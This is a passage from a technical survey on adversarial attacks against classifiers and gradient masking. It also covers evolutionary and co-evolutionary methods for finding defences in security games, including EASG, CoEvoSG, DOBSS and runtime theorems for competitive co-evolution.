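Any x above 8 gets through. If the filter now reports its score rounded to one decimal place but still decides by the exact score, it blocks the same messages as before. The reported score is flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack that starts at x = 0 finds no slope and stops there. A genetic algorithm's population spread between 0 and 12 still receives scores from 0.9 down to 0.3, so selection can move it towards the messages that get through.

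This is called gradient masking. Designers can cause it unintentionally by adding a step that has no useful derivative, such as image compression, and a network can also learn it during training. Alzantot and colleagues cite an analysis by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference relied on gradient masking.

Uesato and colleagues reproduced the evaluations of several defences and then attacked them with methods better suited to each:

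| Defence | Accuracy in the reproduced evaluation | Accuracy under the better attack | Type of better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing images with a generative model | 75% | about 10% | gradient-free |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | gradient-free |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% | gradient, averaged over the randomness |
| Removing the attack with a denoising network | 75% | 0% | gradient through the whole system |

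Two of the four defences failed against ordinary gradient-based attacks once those attacks covered the complete system. Their original evaluations had mostly used attacks built for a different model, such as the undefended network. Weak evaluations were still a problem in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to recent defences broke many that had looked robust in their original evaluations.

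GenAttack gave similar results on defences that preprocess the image. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 95% of images when the defence reduced the number of colours and on 89% when it used JPEG compression, although the JPEG test allowed larger changes to the image. ZOO succeeded on 8% and 0%, respectively. ZOO also avoids using the model's own gradients, but it can still fail because it estimates gradients from tiny changes that these defences can erase.

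Carlini and colleagues use this as a diagnostic. A gradient attack with full access has more information than a gradient-free one, so it should succeed more often, both overall and on almost every individual image. If the gradient-free attack does better, the defence is probably masking its gradients. The adversarially trained network passed the test. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) used SPSA for the same purpose.

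The diagnostic is less clear for discrete inputs, where evolutionary search can beat a gradient attack even without a hidden gradient. EvA does so on ordinary, undefended graph networks because the gradient of the relaxed problem poorly predicts the effect of changing whole links.

Gradient-free attacks can struggle when a defence gives too little feedback or behaves randomly. If the filter in the example returned only "blocked" or "delivered", a population that started below x = 8 would get no guidance. Randomised defences make candidates hard to compare. Against a defence that deleted random pixels and reconstructed the image, GenAttack averaged the results of 32 queries for each evaluation and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and colleagues identified randomised models as the most common type that defeated the gradient-free attacks of 2019.

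### When the attack search scores the defences

A defender can choose among defences by running an attack search against each one and keeping the one that holds up best. The search is then the inner loop of a defence optimiser, so its failures affect which defence the optimiser selects.

Let M(d) be the attacker's payoff that the search measures against defence d, and let g(d) be the amount by which it falls short of the best response:

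M(d) = V(d) − g(d), with g(d) ≥ 0.

The defender wants the defence with the lowest V but can only choose the one with the lowest M. A defence can have a low M because it is strong, which lowers V, or because it makes the search fail, which raises g. If all the candidates are equally strong, the defender will choose the one on which the search performed worst.

Write d₁ for the defence with the lowest M and d₀ for the one with the lowest V. Then

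M(d₁) ≤ M(d₀) ≤ V(d₀) ≤ V(d₁).

The optimiser's reported figure, M(d₁), is therefore at least as good for the defender as what the best available defence can achieve, while the true figure for the chosen defence, V(d₁), is no better than that. Unlike noise in a fitness score, which can make the score too high or too low, the error from an incomplete search always makes the defence look stronger than it is. Testing on more images does not correct it.

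Suppose that the defender compares 100 defences and a successful attack exists against every one of them. The search finds an attack 95% of the time and misses it 5% of the time, independently for each defence. The probability that at least one defence looks strong is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

Although the search classifies each defence correctly 95% of the time, five weak defences will pass on average, and the defender will choose a weak defence that looks strong 99.4% of the time.

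When one strong defence is added, it always passes, but so do about five weak ones, and the defender cannot tell them apart by their scores. A defender who picks at random among those that pass has about a 20% chance of getting the strong one.

Repeating the search independently can help. If the defender runs two searches against each defence and rejects it after any successful attack, the miss rate falls to 0.25%, and the chance that some weak defence passes falls to 22%. With three searches, that chance falls to 1.2%. The defender can get the same result with less computation by repeating the search only on defences that have passed so far, because one successful attack is enough to reject a defence.

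These calculations assume that the search misses at random. If 5% of the defences have a feature that always defeats it, such as a masked gradient, repeating the same search doesn't help and the chance stays at 99.4%. Lowering it requires a second search of a different kind.

Evolving the defences makes such a feature spread. Suppose it starts in 5% of a large population, offspring inherit it, and all the defences are otherwise equally weak. In a tournament of three, a defence with the feature wins whenever at least one is drawn. If a fraction p of the population has the feature, the fraction of parents with it is 1 − (1 − p)³. Ignoring crossover and mutation, the feature goes from 5% to 14%, 37%, 75% and 98% in four generations. The measured attack success rate falls in every generation, although the defences are no harder to attack.

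The same thing can happen in training, without any evolution of defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained against one attack can overfit to it, for example by masking its gradients. Networks trained against a simple one-step gradient attack have learned to do this. The risk of overfitting is another reason to test a network with a different attack from the one used in training.

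Rathore and colleagues used the same genetic attack to tune their defence and to test it. The defence compresses the list of permissions into eight combined features, a number they chose by comparing the accuracy of three detectors before and after the attack. With the defence in place, the attack succeeded on 59.98% of malicious apps, down from 97.48%. The 59.98% is only a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible attack, and a different attack would be needed to tell how much of the improvement is real.

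Stronger inner searches reduce the problem but can require a lot of computation. A defence optimiser with 100 candidates and 50 generations makes 5,000 evaluations. If each evaluation attacks 1,000 images at GenAttack's median of 804 queries, the total is about four billion queries, not counting images on which the search fails. Uesato and colleagues note that adversarial training is practical largely because gradient attacks take orders of magnitude less computation than gradient-free ones. A defence without usable gradients is therefore harder to test and harder to improve through adversarial training.

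## Evolving a randomised defence and comparing it with exact solutions

An optimiser that scores defences with an incomplete attack search tends to pick defences for which the search misses the strongest attacks. If the attacker has few enough options for a program to test them all, each defence gets an exact score, and any remaining error comes from the search over defences. Researchers can measure that error directly if an exact solver can also find the best defence.

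*A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2019) compares evolved defences with exact solutions in security games, where a defender with limited resources protects a set of targets. The defender commits to a mixed strategy because an attacker could plan around a fixed one. The attacker sees the probabilities before responding. Security agencies have used such games to schedule canine patrols at Los Angeles airport and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

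### A list of plans with probabilities

Żychowski and Mańdziuk call their method EASG, for Evolutionary Algorithm for Security Games. Each candidate is a list of pure strategies with their probabilities:

{(d₁, p₁), …, (dₖ, pₖ)}, with p₁ + … + pₖ = 1.

For a guard in a warehouse, each d is a route that fixes where the guard goes at every time step. A defence that mixes five routes needs five entries, however many routes the building allows. This encoding suits the problem because good defences often mix only a few plans. In the longer version of the paper, *Evolution of Strategies in Sequential Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021), the final solutions had 5.2 entries on average and 37 at most.

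The search starts with 100 candidates, each a single random pure strategy played with probability 1. Crossover merges two parents' lists of strategies into one and halves all the probabilities. It then deletes each strategy with probability (1 − p)², where p is that strategy's probability, but always keeps the most probable one. Finally, it rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Without the deletions, the lists would fill up with strategies that the defender almost never uses.

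With the two detectors from earlier, if evading B lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2, the defender does best by running A a quarter of the time. This gives a detection rate of 0.65, compared with 0.2 for always running A and 0.3 for always running B. Crossing these two pure strategies gives an even mix, unless the deletion step removes one of them, which happens a quarter of the time. The attacker's best response to the even mix is to evade A, which gives a detection rate of 0.5.

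If the program adds up duplicate entries, crossing the even mix with "always B" then produces a child with probability 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B. Deletion removes A from this child 56% of the time. Otherwise, the search has reached the optimal defence in two crossovers.

The example works out exactly because halving can produce 1/4. Without the evasion cost, the best probability for A is 5/12, which halving can only approximate with fractions such as 3/8 and 7/16. The error is small, since 7/16 gives a detection rate of 0.5375 instead of 0.55. The deletion step may matter more. An entry with a probability of 5% survives it in only 10% of crossovers, so defences that depend on a rarely used plan are hard to build.

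Mutation changes a candidate's pure strategies but not their probabilities. The program picks one pure strategy and a random time step, then replaces the action at that step and all later ones with random legal actions. It mutates each candidate with probability 0.5, a high rate compared with the usual few per cent per value.

### Scoring against every possible attack

A candidate's fitness is the defender's payoff against the attacker's best response. To find that response, the program checks every pure strategy the attacker has and picks the one with the highest payoff for the attacker, breaking ties in the defender's favour. It can ignore mixed strategies because at least one pure strategy is always a best response. This enumeration takes most of the computing time.

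The two fittest candidates always survive. Tournaments between two candidates fill the other places, and the better one wins 90% of the time. A run stops after 20 generations without improvement. More than half of the runs ended before generation 30, so those runs had found their final answer within about ten generations.

EASG computes the attacker's best reply exactly, so the payoff it reports is what the defender would get against a perfectly informed attacker in the model, provided ties are broken in the defender's favour. If EASG stops early, it may miss a better defence, but it will not overstate the strength of the one it chose. The attack searches in the previous section could overstate a defence's strength.

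### Comparison with two exact solvers

The researchers tested EASG on 300 games of three types:

- In warehouse games, a guard and an intruder move between rooms and corridors, and the intruder tries to reach a target without meeting the guard.
- In search games, the defender has several guards, each confined to part of the graph. The attacker leaves traces that guards can find, but can spend an extra time step erasing them.
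- In FlipIt games, the players compete for control of the machines in a computer network. Each step, both choose one machine to take over, pay for the attempt and collect rewards for the machines they hold.

To find the optimum, the researchers ran two exact solvers for up to 200 hours per game. Both use mixed-integer linear programming, which extends linear programming to variables that must be whole numbers. At least one of them solved 205 of the games. In the table, a gap is the difference between the optimal payoff and EASG's.

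| Game type | Games solved exactly | Optimum found by EASG | Mean gap | Worst gap | Worst gap as a share of the payoff range, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 150 | 72 | 0.0013 | 0.0127 | 3.7% |
| Search | 60 of 90 | 28 | 0.0253 | 0.0955 | 12.2% |
| FlipIt | 45 of 60 | 33 | 0.0087 | 0.0321 | 6.4% |

The last percentage, published as 6.4%, looks like a mistake. The researchers rescaled the FlipIt payoffs to run from −1 to 1, so the range is 2 and a gap of 0.0321 is 1.6% of it. Doubling the gap instead of halving it would give 6.4%.

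EASG did worst on the search games, probably because their strategies are the most complicated. Each strategy needs a separate plan for every guard, and for every place and time that guard might find a trace. Larger populations solved more of these games but took longer. Restricting mutation to the parts of the plan that affect the attacker's best response raised the share of search games solved from 47% to 64%. Adding a mutation that assigns a new probability to one entry raised it only to 51%.

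The 2021 paper also compares EASG with O2UCT, a method that samples the attacker's strategies with a tree search. EASG found the optimum more often in search games (47% against 37%) and FlipIt games (73% against 58%), and slightly less often in warehouse games. But O2UCT's worst results were closer to the optimum in all three types of game, with gaps of 0.006, 0.058 and 0.012. A defender who wants to avoid a bad result might therefore prefer O2UCT.

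### How much thirty runs prove

The researchers ran EASG 30 times on each of the 205 games and counted the optimum as found if any run reached it. EASG found the optimum in 133 games, reaching it in all 30 runs for 82 of them (62%) and in only one run for 23 (17%). Based on the published counts, a single run on a randomly chosen game would find the optimum 47% to 53% of the time, compared with 65% for 30 runs.

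The worst gaps in the table probably also come from the best of the 30 runs. The axis of the published histogram of individual runs extends to 0.45, several times the largest gap in the table. A user who runs EASG once should therefore expect larger errors than those in the table.

If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

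If each run has a 1-in-30 chance of finding a game's optimum, the chance that at least one of 30 runs finds it is 1 − (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.64. Someone who repeated all 30 runs on that game would therefore miss the optimum 36% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would take 89 runs.

A single success also gives only a rough estimate of p, the chance of success per run. With one success in 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 17%. Another 30 runs would find the optimum only 2.5% of the time if p were at the low end of that range, and almost always if it were at the high end.

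Failures are also hard to interpret. If EASG has a 1-in-30 chance of finding a game's optimum in each run, it has a 37% chance of succeeding exactly once in 30 runs and a 36% chance of never succeeding. Some of the 72 games in which EASG never found the optimum may therefore be no harder than the 23 in which it succeeded once.

In practice, users don't know the optimum and can only check whether their runs agree. All 30 runs gave the same payoff in 45% of the 300 games, or about 135. That payoff is known to be optimal in only 82 of them. In the other 53 or so, it was either below the known optimum or impossible to check. Agreement shows that the search is stable, but the runs can all reach the same local optimum.

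### Games too large to check

The exact solvers failed on 95 games, including every warehouse game with seven or eight time steps. A heuristic is most useful on games of this size, but without exact solutions its payoff gap there is unknown. *Coevolution of players strategies in security games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2023) reports averages that suggest the gap may grow with the number of time steps. In warehouse games, EASG's mean payoff matches the exact solver's at three time steps and falls 0.004 short at six. In FlipIt games, the shortfall rises from 0.003 at three steps to 0.012 at five. Search games show no clear trend. The averages for the two methods may not cover exactly the same games.

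The choice of test games also affects how good a heuristic looks. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on realistic benchmarks for security games, shows that the leader in large Stackelberg games with random payoffs loses little by mixing only a few pure strategies, and it derives a bound on that loss. A search that favours such small mixtures could do well on these games without being good at harder ones. EASG's test games have more structure, but many of their payoffs are also random.

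None of these defences is a learned classifier. A program can calculate the payoff of a warehouse route from a few rules, whereas a defence that chooses at random from several trained networks would have to face every possible altered input. EASG could still evolve the probability of choosing each network, but the program could enumerate the attacker's responses only from a fixed list of attacks, so the resulting payoff would hold only against those attacks.

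### Several types of attacker

A defender often doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces. Gottipati and Paruchuri (2021), in *A Genetic Algorithm Approach to Compute Mixed Strategy Solutions*, studied a security agent who patrols two houses in a chosen order while a robber picks one house to rob. Robbers differ in how much they value the goods and how much they fear being caught. The agent knows the probability of each type but not which type will turn up. For a mixed strategy x, the fitness is

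F(x) = Σₜ πₜ vₜ(x, aₜ(x)),

where πₜ is the probability of type t, aₜ(x) is that type's best response to x, and vₜ is the agent's payoff against it. Each robber has only 10 or 20 houses to choose from, so the replies are again exact.

The exact method described earlier solves one linear program for each possible reply. With several types of robber, it needs one for each combination of the types' replies. Ten houses and 14 types give 10¹⁴ combinations, though practical exact solvers avoid listing them all.

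Gottipati and Paruchuri encode a mixed strategy as one probability for every pure strategy, including those with probability zero. Ten houses give 90 ordered patrols of two houses, so each candidate has 90 numbers. With 20 houses, it has 380. The first population of 50 includes the best pure strategy, so the search starts from that payoff and can only improve on it. Mutation adds 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 to one probability, rescales the list to add up to 1, and keeps the change if the fitness rises.

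One of their small examples shows why probabilities need fine adjustment. The leader chooses between actions a and b, and the follower between c and d:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff. If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower prefers d when p is below 2/3, and the leader gets 3 + p. Above 2/3, the follower switches to c and the leader gets 1 + p. The leader's payoff therefore drops from 3.65 at p = 0.65 to 1.7 at p = 0.7. The optimum, about 3.67, is at the edge of this drop.

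Adding 0.05 to p = 0.65 and rescaling gives 0.70/1.05, which is exactly 2/3. The follower is then indifferent, and the program may score the candidate at 3.67 or 1.67 depending on how it breaks ties. Without a tolerance for near-ties, a rounding error could decide the score. A game with more types of follower has more of these thresholds, because each type changes its reply at a different point.

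The researchers compared the genetic algorithm with DOBSS, an exact solver, allowing each an hour per game. If DOBSS ran out of time, they substituted the best pure strategy. All payoffs run from 0 to 1. The averages cover games with 1 to 14 types of robber for 10 houses and 1 to 8 types for 20 houses.

| Method | 10 houses | 20 houses |
|---|---|---|
| Best pure strategy | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.487 | 0.498 |
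| DOBSS, or the best pure strategy if it ran out of time | 0.514 | 0.536 |

The genetic algorithm improved on the best pure strategy by 3.2% and 3.3%, while DOBSS with the fallback improved on it by 8.8% and 11.2%. The genetic algorithm achieved about a third of the improvement known to be possible. The true share is probably lower, because the fallback uses a pure strategy in place of the optimum in the games that DOBSS could not finish.

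Gottipati and Paruchuri also report that their algorithm does much better than DOBSS alone, which averages 0.411 and 0.375. Those averages count every unfinished game as zero, although a defender without an optimal mixture could still use the best pure strategy, which takes less than a second to compute. The genetic algorithm's main advantage is speed on some of the larger games. With 10 houses and 14 types, it took about six minutes, while DOBSS reached the one-hour limit. With 20 houses, however, the genetic algorithm reached the limit at seven types and DOBSS at six.

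### Moving-target defences

A moving-target defence changes a system's configuration at random so that attackers cannot prepare for a specific one. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) models a web application with four valid configurations and three types of attacker, with 34, 269 and 48 possible attacks respectively. The computed mixed strategy protected the application better than switching uniformly at random, and it used fewer than all four configurations. *EI-MTD* (2020) also uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game, to defend machine learning models on edge devices against adversarial attacks.

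The web application is small enough that a genetic algorithm has little advantage. The three types have 439,008 combinations of replies. Ignoring the cost of switching, each combination needs a linear program with only four probabilities, and a computer can solve them all.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) also compares two methods with exact solutions. The first, a heuristic called RADAR, chooses a single configuration and falls 3.64% short of the exact optimum on average. The second, RGR, uses RADAR to build up a small set of strategies and solves the game over that set. Its payoffs differ from those of the exact mixed Stackelberg solutions by 0.433% on average. Both figures come from games small enough to enumerate, so the gap on larger games is uncertain, as it is for EASG.

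### Replacing the full list of attacks

EASG tests each defence against every possible sequence of attacker moves, which limits the size of game it can handle. In a FlipIt game with 40 machines and 20 time steps, there are roughly 10³² (40²⁰) sequences, too many for a program to test. Żychowski and Mańdziuk's 2023 method, CoEvoSG, instead tests each defence against an evolving population of 200 attacks. Its computing time stayed nearly constant as the games grew.

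In the games that an exact solver could finish, CoEvoSG found the optimum in 29 of 45 FlipIt games, 38 of 60 warehouse games and 17 of 60 search games. (The paper gives the warehouse result as 68%, but 38 of 60 is 63%.) The mean gaps from the optimum were 0.0137, 0.0023 and 0.0102, respectively. The 2019 tests used a partly different set of games, so the counts don't show which method is better. Where the 2023 paper ran both methods, EASG's average payoffs were 0.002 to 0.003 higher.

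In over 84% of cases, the population contained the attacker's true best response, so the defence's score was exact. In the remaining cases, the score was an estimate, usually too high because the evolved attackers had missed a more damaging reply. In one run shown in the paper, the estimate became reliable only from generation 145. If the attacker has few enough options, enumerating them once for the final defence would give its true payoff, but this is impossible for the largest games.

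Scores also become estimates when the attacker does not reason perfectly. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) uses a neural network trained on past data to predict the defender's payoff against such an attacker. The search then depends on how accurately the network scores the strategies that evolution produces, which may differ from those in the training data.

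Mixed strategies can also help the search for a learned classifier. *Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret* (2023) evolves decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple tests, alongside perturbations of the data. It scores the trees by minimax regret, the largest amount by which a classifier falls short of the best one for the same perturbation. The algorithm keeps an archive of earlier strategies and tests new candidates against them. On one dataset, with the largest archive, the regret was 0.290 when the archive held mixed strategies and 0.310 when it held only the best individuals. These figures measure how the archive affects the search, not what a defender would gain by randomising the final classifier or how far the evolved trees are from the optimum.

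## Evolving attackers and defenders together

In co-evolution, attackers and defenders form two populations, and each candidate's fitness depends on how it does against members of the other population. CoEvoSG, for example, tested each defence against 200 attacks that were evolving at the same time.

An early success involved sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. In 1990 Hillis evolved the networks together with the lists that tested them, so that lists that exposed a fault multiplied. Lehre and Lin (2024) point out in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* that this gave much better networks than evolving the networks alone, though it is still unclear why.

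Co-evolution suits security problems because it needs neither a complete list of attacks nor a separate search for the best response to every defence. However, it has no fixed measure of progress, and both populations can keep changing for thousands of generations without getting any closer to an equilibrium.

### One generation with two populations

A typical generation runs as follows:

1. Pair defenders with attackers and compute the payoffs for each meeting.
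2. Combine each candidate's payoffs into one fitness score.
3. Select parents within each population, so that defenders compete with defenders and attackers with attackers.
4. Produce the next generation of each by crossover and mutation.

The pairing in step 1 largely determines how much computation the search needs. With 200 candidates on each side, a full round robin takes 40,000 evaluations per generation. Pairing each defender with ten random attackers takes only 2,000, but the scores then depend on which opponents each candidate happens to meet. Pairing each candidate with only the best opponent from the previous generation takes 400, but each population then adapts to a single opponent that may soon disappear.

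Some algorithms update both populations at once, and others alternate, so that the attackers stay fixed while the defenders change.

### Averages, worst cases and dominance

The choice made in step 2 can change the result completely. Suppose that defenders in the two-detector game can mix, and that the current population of ten attackers has six that evade A and four that evade B. Three defenders get these detection rates:

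| Defender | Against "evade A" | Against "evade B" | Average over the ten | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Runs A with probability 5/12 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always runs A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

A defender that always runs B scores higher on average than the equilibrium mixture, but lower in the worst case. Averaging over the ten attackers is equivalent to scoring against one attacker who evades A 60% of the time, and the best response to that attacker is to always run B. The attackers will then adapt to B, and the advantage will disappear.

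In *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023) study Bilinear, a game with the same saddle shape as the two-detector game. They prove that their algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium efficiently when it scores candidates by their worst result, but almost always needs exponential time when it scores them by their average result.

Worst-case scoring works in the table only because both attacks are present. If all ten attackers evaded A, the worst case would favour "always B" too. One unusual attacker can also determine a defender's score, and if the payoffs are noisy, the lowest payoff may only reflect bad luck.

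Pairwise dominance avoids combining scores at all. It compares two attacker-defender pairs. Let g(d, a) be the defender's payoff in a zero-sum game. The pair (d₁, a₁) dominates (d₂, a₂) if

g(d₁, a₂) ≥ g(d₁, a₁) ≥ g(d₂, a₁).

The right-hand inequality means that d₁ does at least as well against a₁ as d₂ does. The left-hand inequality means that d₁'s payoff against a₁ is no higher than its payoff against a₂. Each comparison needs only three evaluations, however large the populations are.

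### Why a rising score need not mean progress

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a candidate's score depends only on its encoding. In co-evolution, it also depends on the opponents in the run. The defender that always runs B scores 0.60 on average against the ten attackers above. If two of them switch from evading A to evading B, the same defender scores 0.50. If attackers instead switched from evading B to evading A, its score would rise, and a graph of fitness over time would show an improvement even though the defence had not changed.

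Scores can also stay flat while both populations improve. Suppose attacks and defences each have a strength from 0 to 100, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence. If both populations rise together from 10 to 90, the defenders win about as often at the end as at the start, even though the final defences would stop every early attack.

Scores from different generations are therefore comparable only if the candidates face the same opponents. One way to ensure this is to save candidates from several generations and have them all play each other afterwards.

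### Best replies that never settle

Cycling means that the players keep returning to strategies they have already abandoned. It happens in the two-detector game if the players use pure strategies and take turns to switch to a best response:

| Step | Player who switches | Defender runs | Attacker evades | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | A | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | defender | B | A | 0.8 |
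| 3 | attacker | B | B | 0.3 |
| 4 | defender | A | B | 0.9 |
| 5 | attacker | A | A | 0.2 |

Step 5 is the same as step 1, so the sequence repeats forever, even though every switch is the best available. The exploitability of the four pairs of strategies is 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the players never get close to an equilibrium. Stopping at step 4 would give a detection rate of 90%, and stopping one step later would give 20%.

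The detection rate averages 0.55 over the cycle, which happens to equal the rate at the mixed equilibrium. An average over many generations can therefore look right even when the strategies in the populations are wrong.

Larger populations of pure strategies can cycle in the same way. With average scoring, defenders do better by running A while fewer than half of the attackers evade A, and attackers do better by evading A while more than 5/12 of the defenders run it. If 70% of the defenders run A and 70% of the attackers evade it, defenders start to switch away from A. Once fewer than 5/12 of them still run it, attackers start to stop evading A, and defenders return to A when fewer than half of the attackers still evade it. The shares circle the equilibrium, and strong selection makes them overshoot it.

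Pairwise dominance does not remove the cycle. In the table, the pair at each step dominates the pair before it, so no pair is best. Lehre (2024) shows in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* that dominance can also be cyclic in the Bilinear game.

### Forgetting and lost selection pressure

Forgetting means that a population loses a useful strategy because it gives no advantage against current opponents. Suppose a spam filter has evolved a rule against misspelled words that depends on ten bits of its encoding. Spammers then stop misspelling words, so the rule no longer affects fitness. If each bit has a 1% chance of mutating per generation, the chance that none of the ten bits has mutated in a line of descendants after 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Misspelling then works again, and the filters have to rediscover the rule.

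A search can also reach the equilibrium and then move away from it. Lehre and Lin give the example of RLS-PD, an algorithm that keeps one attacker and one defender. *Runtime Analysis of a Co-Evolutionary Algorithm* (Hevia Fajardo, Lehre and Lin, 2023) analysed its behaviour on Bilinear.

Loss of selection pressure, also called disengagement, occurs when one side is so strong that all its opponents get the same score. For example, each strategy in a game could be a string of 100 bits whose strength is the number of ones, and an attack could succeed only if it has more ones than the defence. If the defender has 50 ones, the attacker has 51 and each bit mutates with a probability of 1%, about 27% of the defender's children will stop the attack, so selection can keep those and drop the rest.

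If the attacker has 60 ones instead, fewer than one child in ten billion will stop it. In practice every child scores zero, so selection picks among them at random, even though a defence with 59 ones would be far closer to success than one with 50. The defenders therefore drift, and so do the attackers, because every attack succeeds.

### Archives and diversity

The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents. In 1997 Rosin and Belew proposed a "hall of fame" that saves the best individual of each generation. New candidates face a sample from this archive as well as the current population. In the spam example, a few archived spammers that misspell words would be enough to keep the rule useful.

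How the algorithm scores candidates against the archive still matters. In the two-detector game, scoring each defender by its worst result against an archive of both attacks would stop the cycle. But defenders limited to pure strategies would settle on B, which guarantees a rate of 0.3, while the equilibrium mixture guarantees 0.55.

Averaging over the whole history works better here. In fictitious play, each player always chooses a best response to the average of everything the other has played so far. Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games with a finite payoff table, the long-run frequencies of the players' strategies approach equilibrium. The proof requires exact best responses, and its result applies to the mixture of past strategies, not the last one played. A genetic search does not automatically provide exact best responses or this mixture.

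Archives also take computing time. If one attacker is saved per generation, then after 500 generations, testing 200 defenders against every saved attacker takes 100,000 evaluations per generation. Testing against a sample of the archive takes fewer evaluations, but it may miss the one old attack that a new defence fails against. And an archive can contain only attacks that the search has found.

Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory, from 2003, stores a mixed strategy instead of a list of winners. The memory holds the strategies found so far, and a linear program computes an equilibrium mixture over them. The evolutionary search looks for a strategy that beats this mixture. If it finds one, the method adds it to the memory and recomputes the mixture. Ficici and Pollack designed the method for games in which both players have the same options. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis later extended it to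 games in which the players' options differ by giving each player its own memory.

In the two-detector game, the searches need to find only two new strategies if the defender's memory starts with only A and the attacker's with only "evade A". The defender's search finds B, which raises detection from 0.2 to 0.8. The attacker's search then finds "evade B", which lowers it to 0.3. Solving the full table of two detectors and two attacks with the linear program gives the equilibrium mixtures and a detection rate of 0.55. No further search can find a strategy that beats either side's mixture.

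If the search misses a stronger attack, however, the memory will hold an equilibrium of a game that leaves that attack out. The memory may also have to hold many strategies at once, and a size limit can force it to drop one that the mixture will need later. The decision-tree experiments described earlier suggest that mixtures are still worth storing, since an archive that included them gave lower regret than one containing only individual winners.

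Diversity maintenance is meant to keep a population from losing rare skills. In Rosin and Belew's competitive fitness sharing, beating an attacker is worth one point, divided equally among the defenders that beat it. If nine defenders stop attack X and a tenth is the only one to stop attack Y, each of the nine gets 1/9 of a point and the tenth gets a full point. This protects a rare skill as long as some attacker still tests it, but it can also protect a defender whose only skill is stopping an attack that nobody would use.

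*Peer Pressure* (2026) tested the effect of diversity among models trained to find vulnerabilities in code. Its system removes weak detectors and rewards differences between the four that remain. Without both mechanisms, balanced accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.6% over 12 runs, and the number of runs that collapsed rose from one to five. Replacing mutation and crossover with copying made no significant difference, so in this system the benefit came from keeping the detectors different.

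### What a runtime theorem measures

Researchers have recently begun to prove how long co-evolution takes on simple games. Lehre defines runtime as the number of interactions before the two populations contain a target pair, such as an equilibrium. An algorithm is efficient if this number grows at most polynomially with the length of the strategies.

This definition counts the time until the pair first appears. It does not require the populations to keep the pair, and it includes no rule for recognising the pair or stopping. An algorithm with a guaranteed short runtime can therefore still cycle or forget.

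### Pairwise dominance on Bilinear

In Bilinear, each strategy is a string of n bits, and only the number of ones matters. With |d| and |a| for the number of ones in the defender's and attacker's strings, the defender's payoff is

g(d, a) = |a|(|d| − βn) − αn|d|,

where α and β are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The equilibrium is at |d| = βn and |a| = αn. Rearranging the formula shows the saddle shape:

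g(d, a) = (|d| − βn)(|a| − αn) − αβn².

In the two-detector game, if the defender runs A with probability p and the attacker evades B with probability r, the detection rate is 0.55 + 1.2(p − 5/12)(r − 1/2). Encoding p and r as shares of ones therefore turns the game into Bilinear with β = 5/12 and α = 1/2.

Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, starts with λ random defenders and λ random attackers. To produce each new pair, it draws two attacker-defender pairs at random and keeps the first if it dominates the second, or the second otherwise. It then flips each bit in that pair with probability χ/n, which gives an average of χ flips per string.

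Lehre proves that the populations contain an approximate solution after a number of interactions on the order of λ³n, with a probability that can be made as high as desired by allowing a constant factor more time. "Approximate" means that both strings are within εn ones of the equilibrium. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The equilibrium is near a corner, with α − ε at least 4/5 and β below ε.
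- The population size λ is at least 2,000 ln n and grows no faster than a polynomial in n.
- The mutation rate χ is a small constant, which works out at less than 0.0121, or about one flipped bit in every 83 strings.

The proof covers part of a turn by the populations around the saddle. At first, most defenders have more than βn ones and most attackers have fewer than αn, so both populations lose ones. Once enough defenders have fewer than βn ones, the attackers start to gain ones and approach αn. The theorem covers the populations only up to this point.

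The two-detector game falls outside the theorem because its α is only 1/2. Lehre reports that in experiments PDCoEA found the exact solution for any α and β when its parameters were suitable, but this is unproven. The theorem's upper bound on running time is also far too large to be a useful estimate. For n = 1,000, each side's population must have almost 14,000 members, and the bound exceeds 10¹⁷ interactions.

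### The mutation-rate threshold

Lehre's other main theorem shows that if χ is a constant above ln 2 (about 0.69), PDCoEA needs exponential time with overwhelming probability, whatever the payoff function. The theorem assumes that the population size is polynomial and that the target is not too large a part of the search space.

Even a string that wins every comparison becomes a parent fewer than two times per generation on average. Each copy escapes mutation with a probability of about e^(−χ), so the expected number of exact copies is at most 2e^(−χ). This limit falls below 1 when χ exceeds ln 2. At χ = 1, a common setting in other evolutionary algorithms, the limit is 0.74, so good strings disappear faster than selection can copy them.

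Between 0.0121 and 0.69, neither theorem applies. Most practical settings for PDCoEA are in that range.

### Diagonal games

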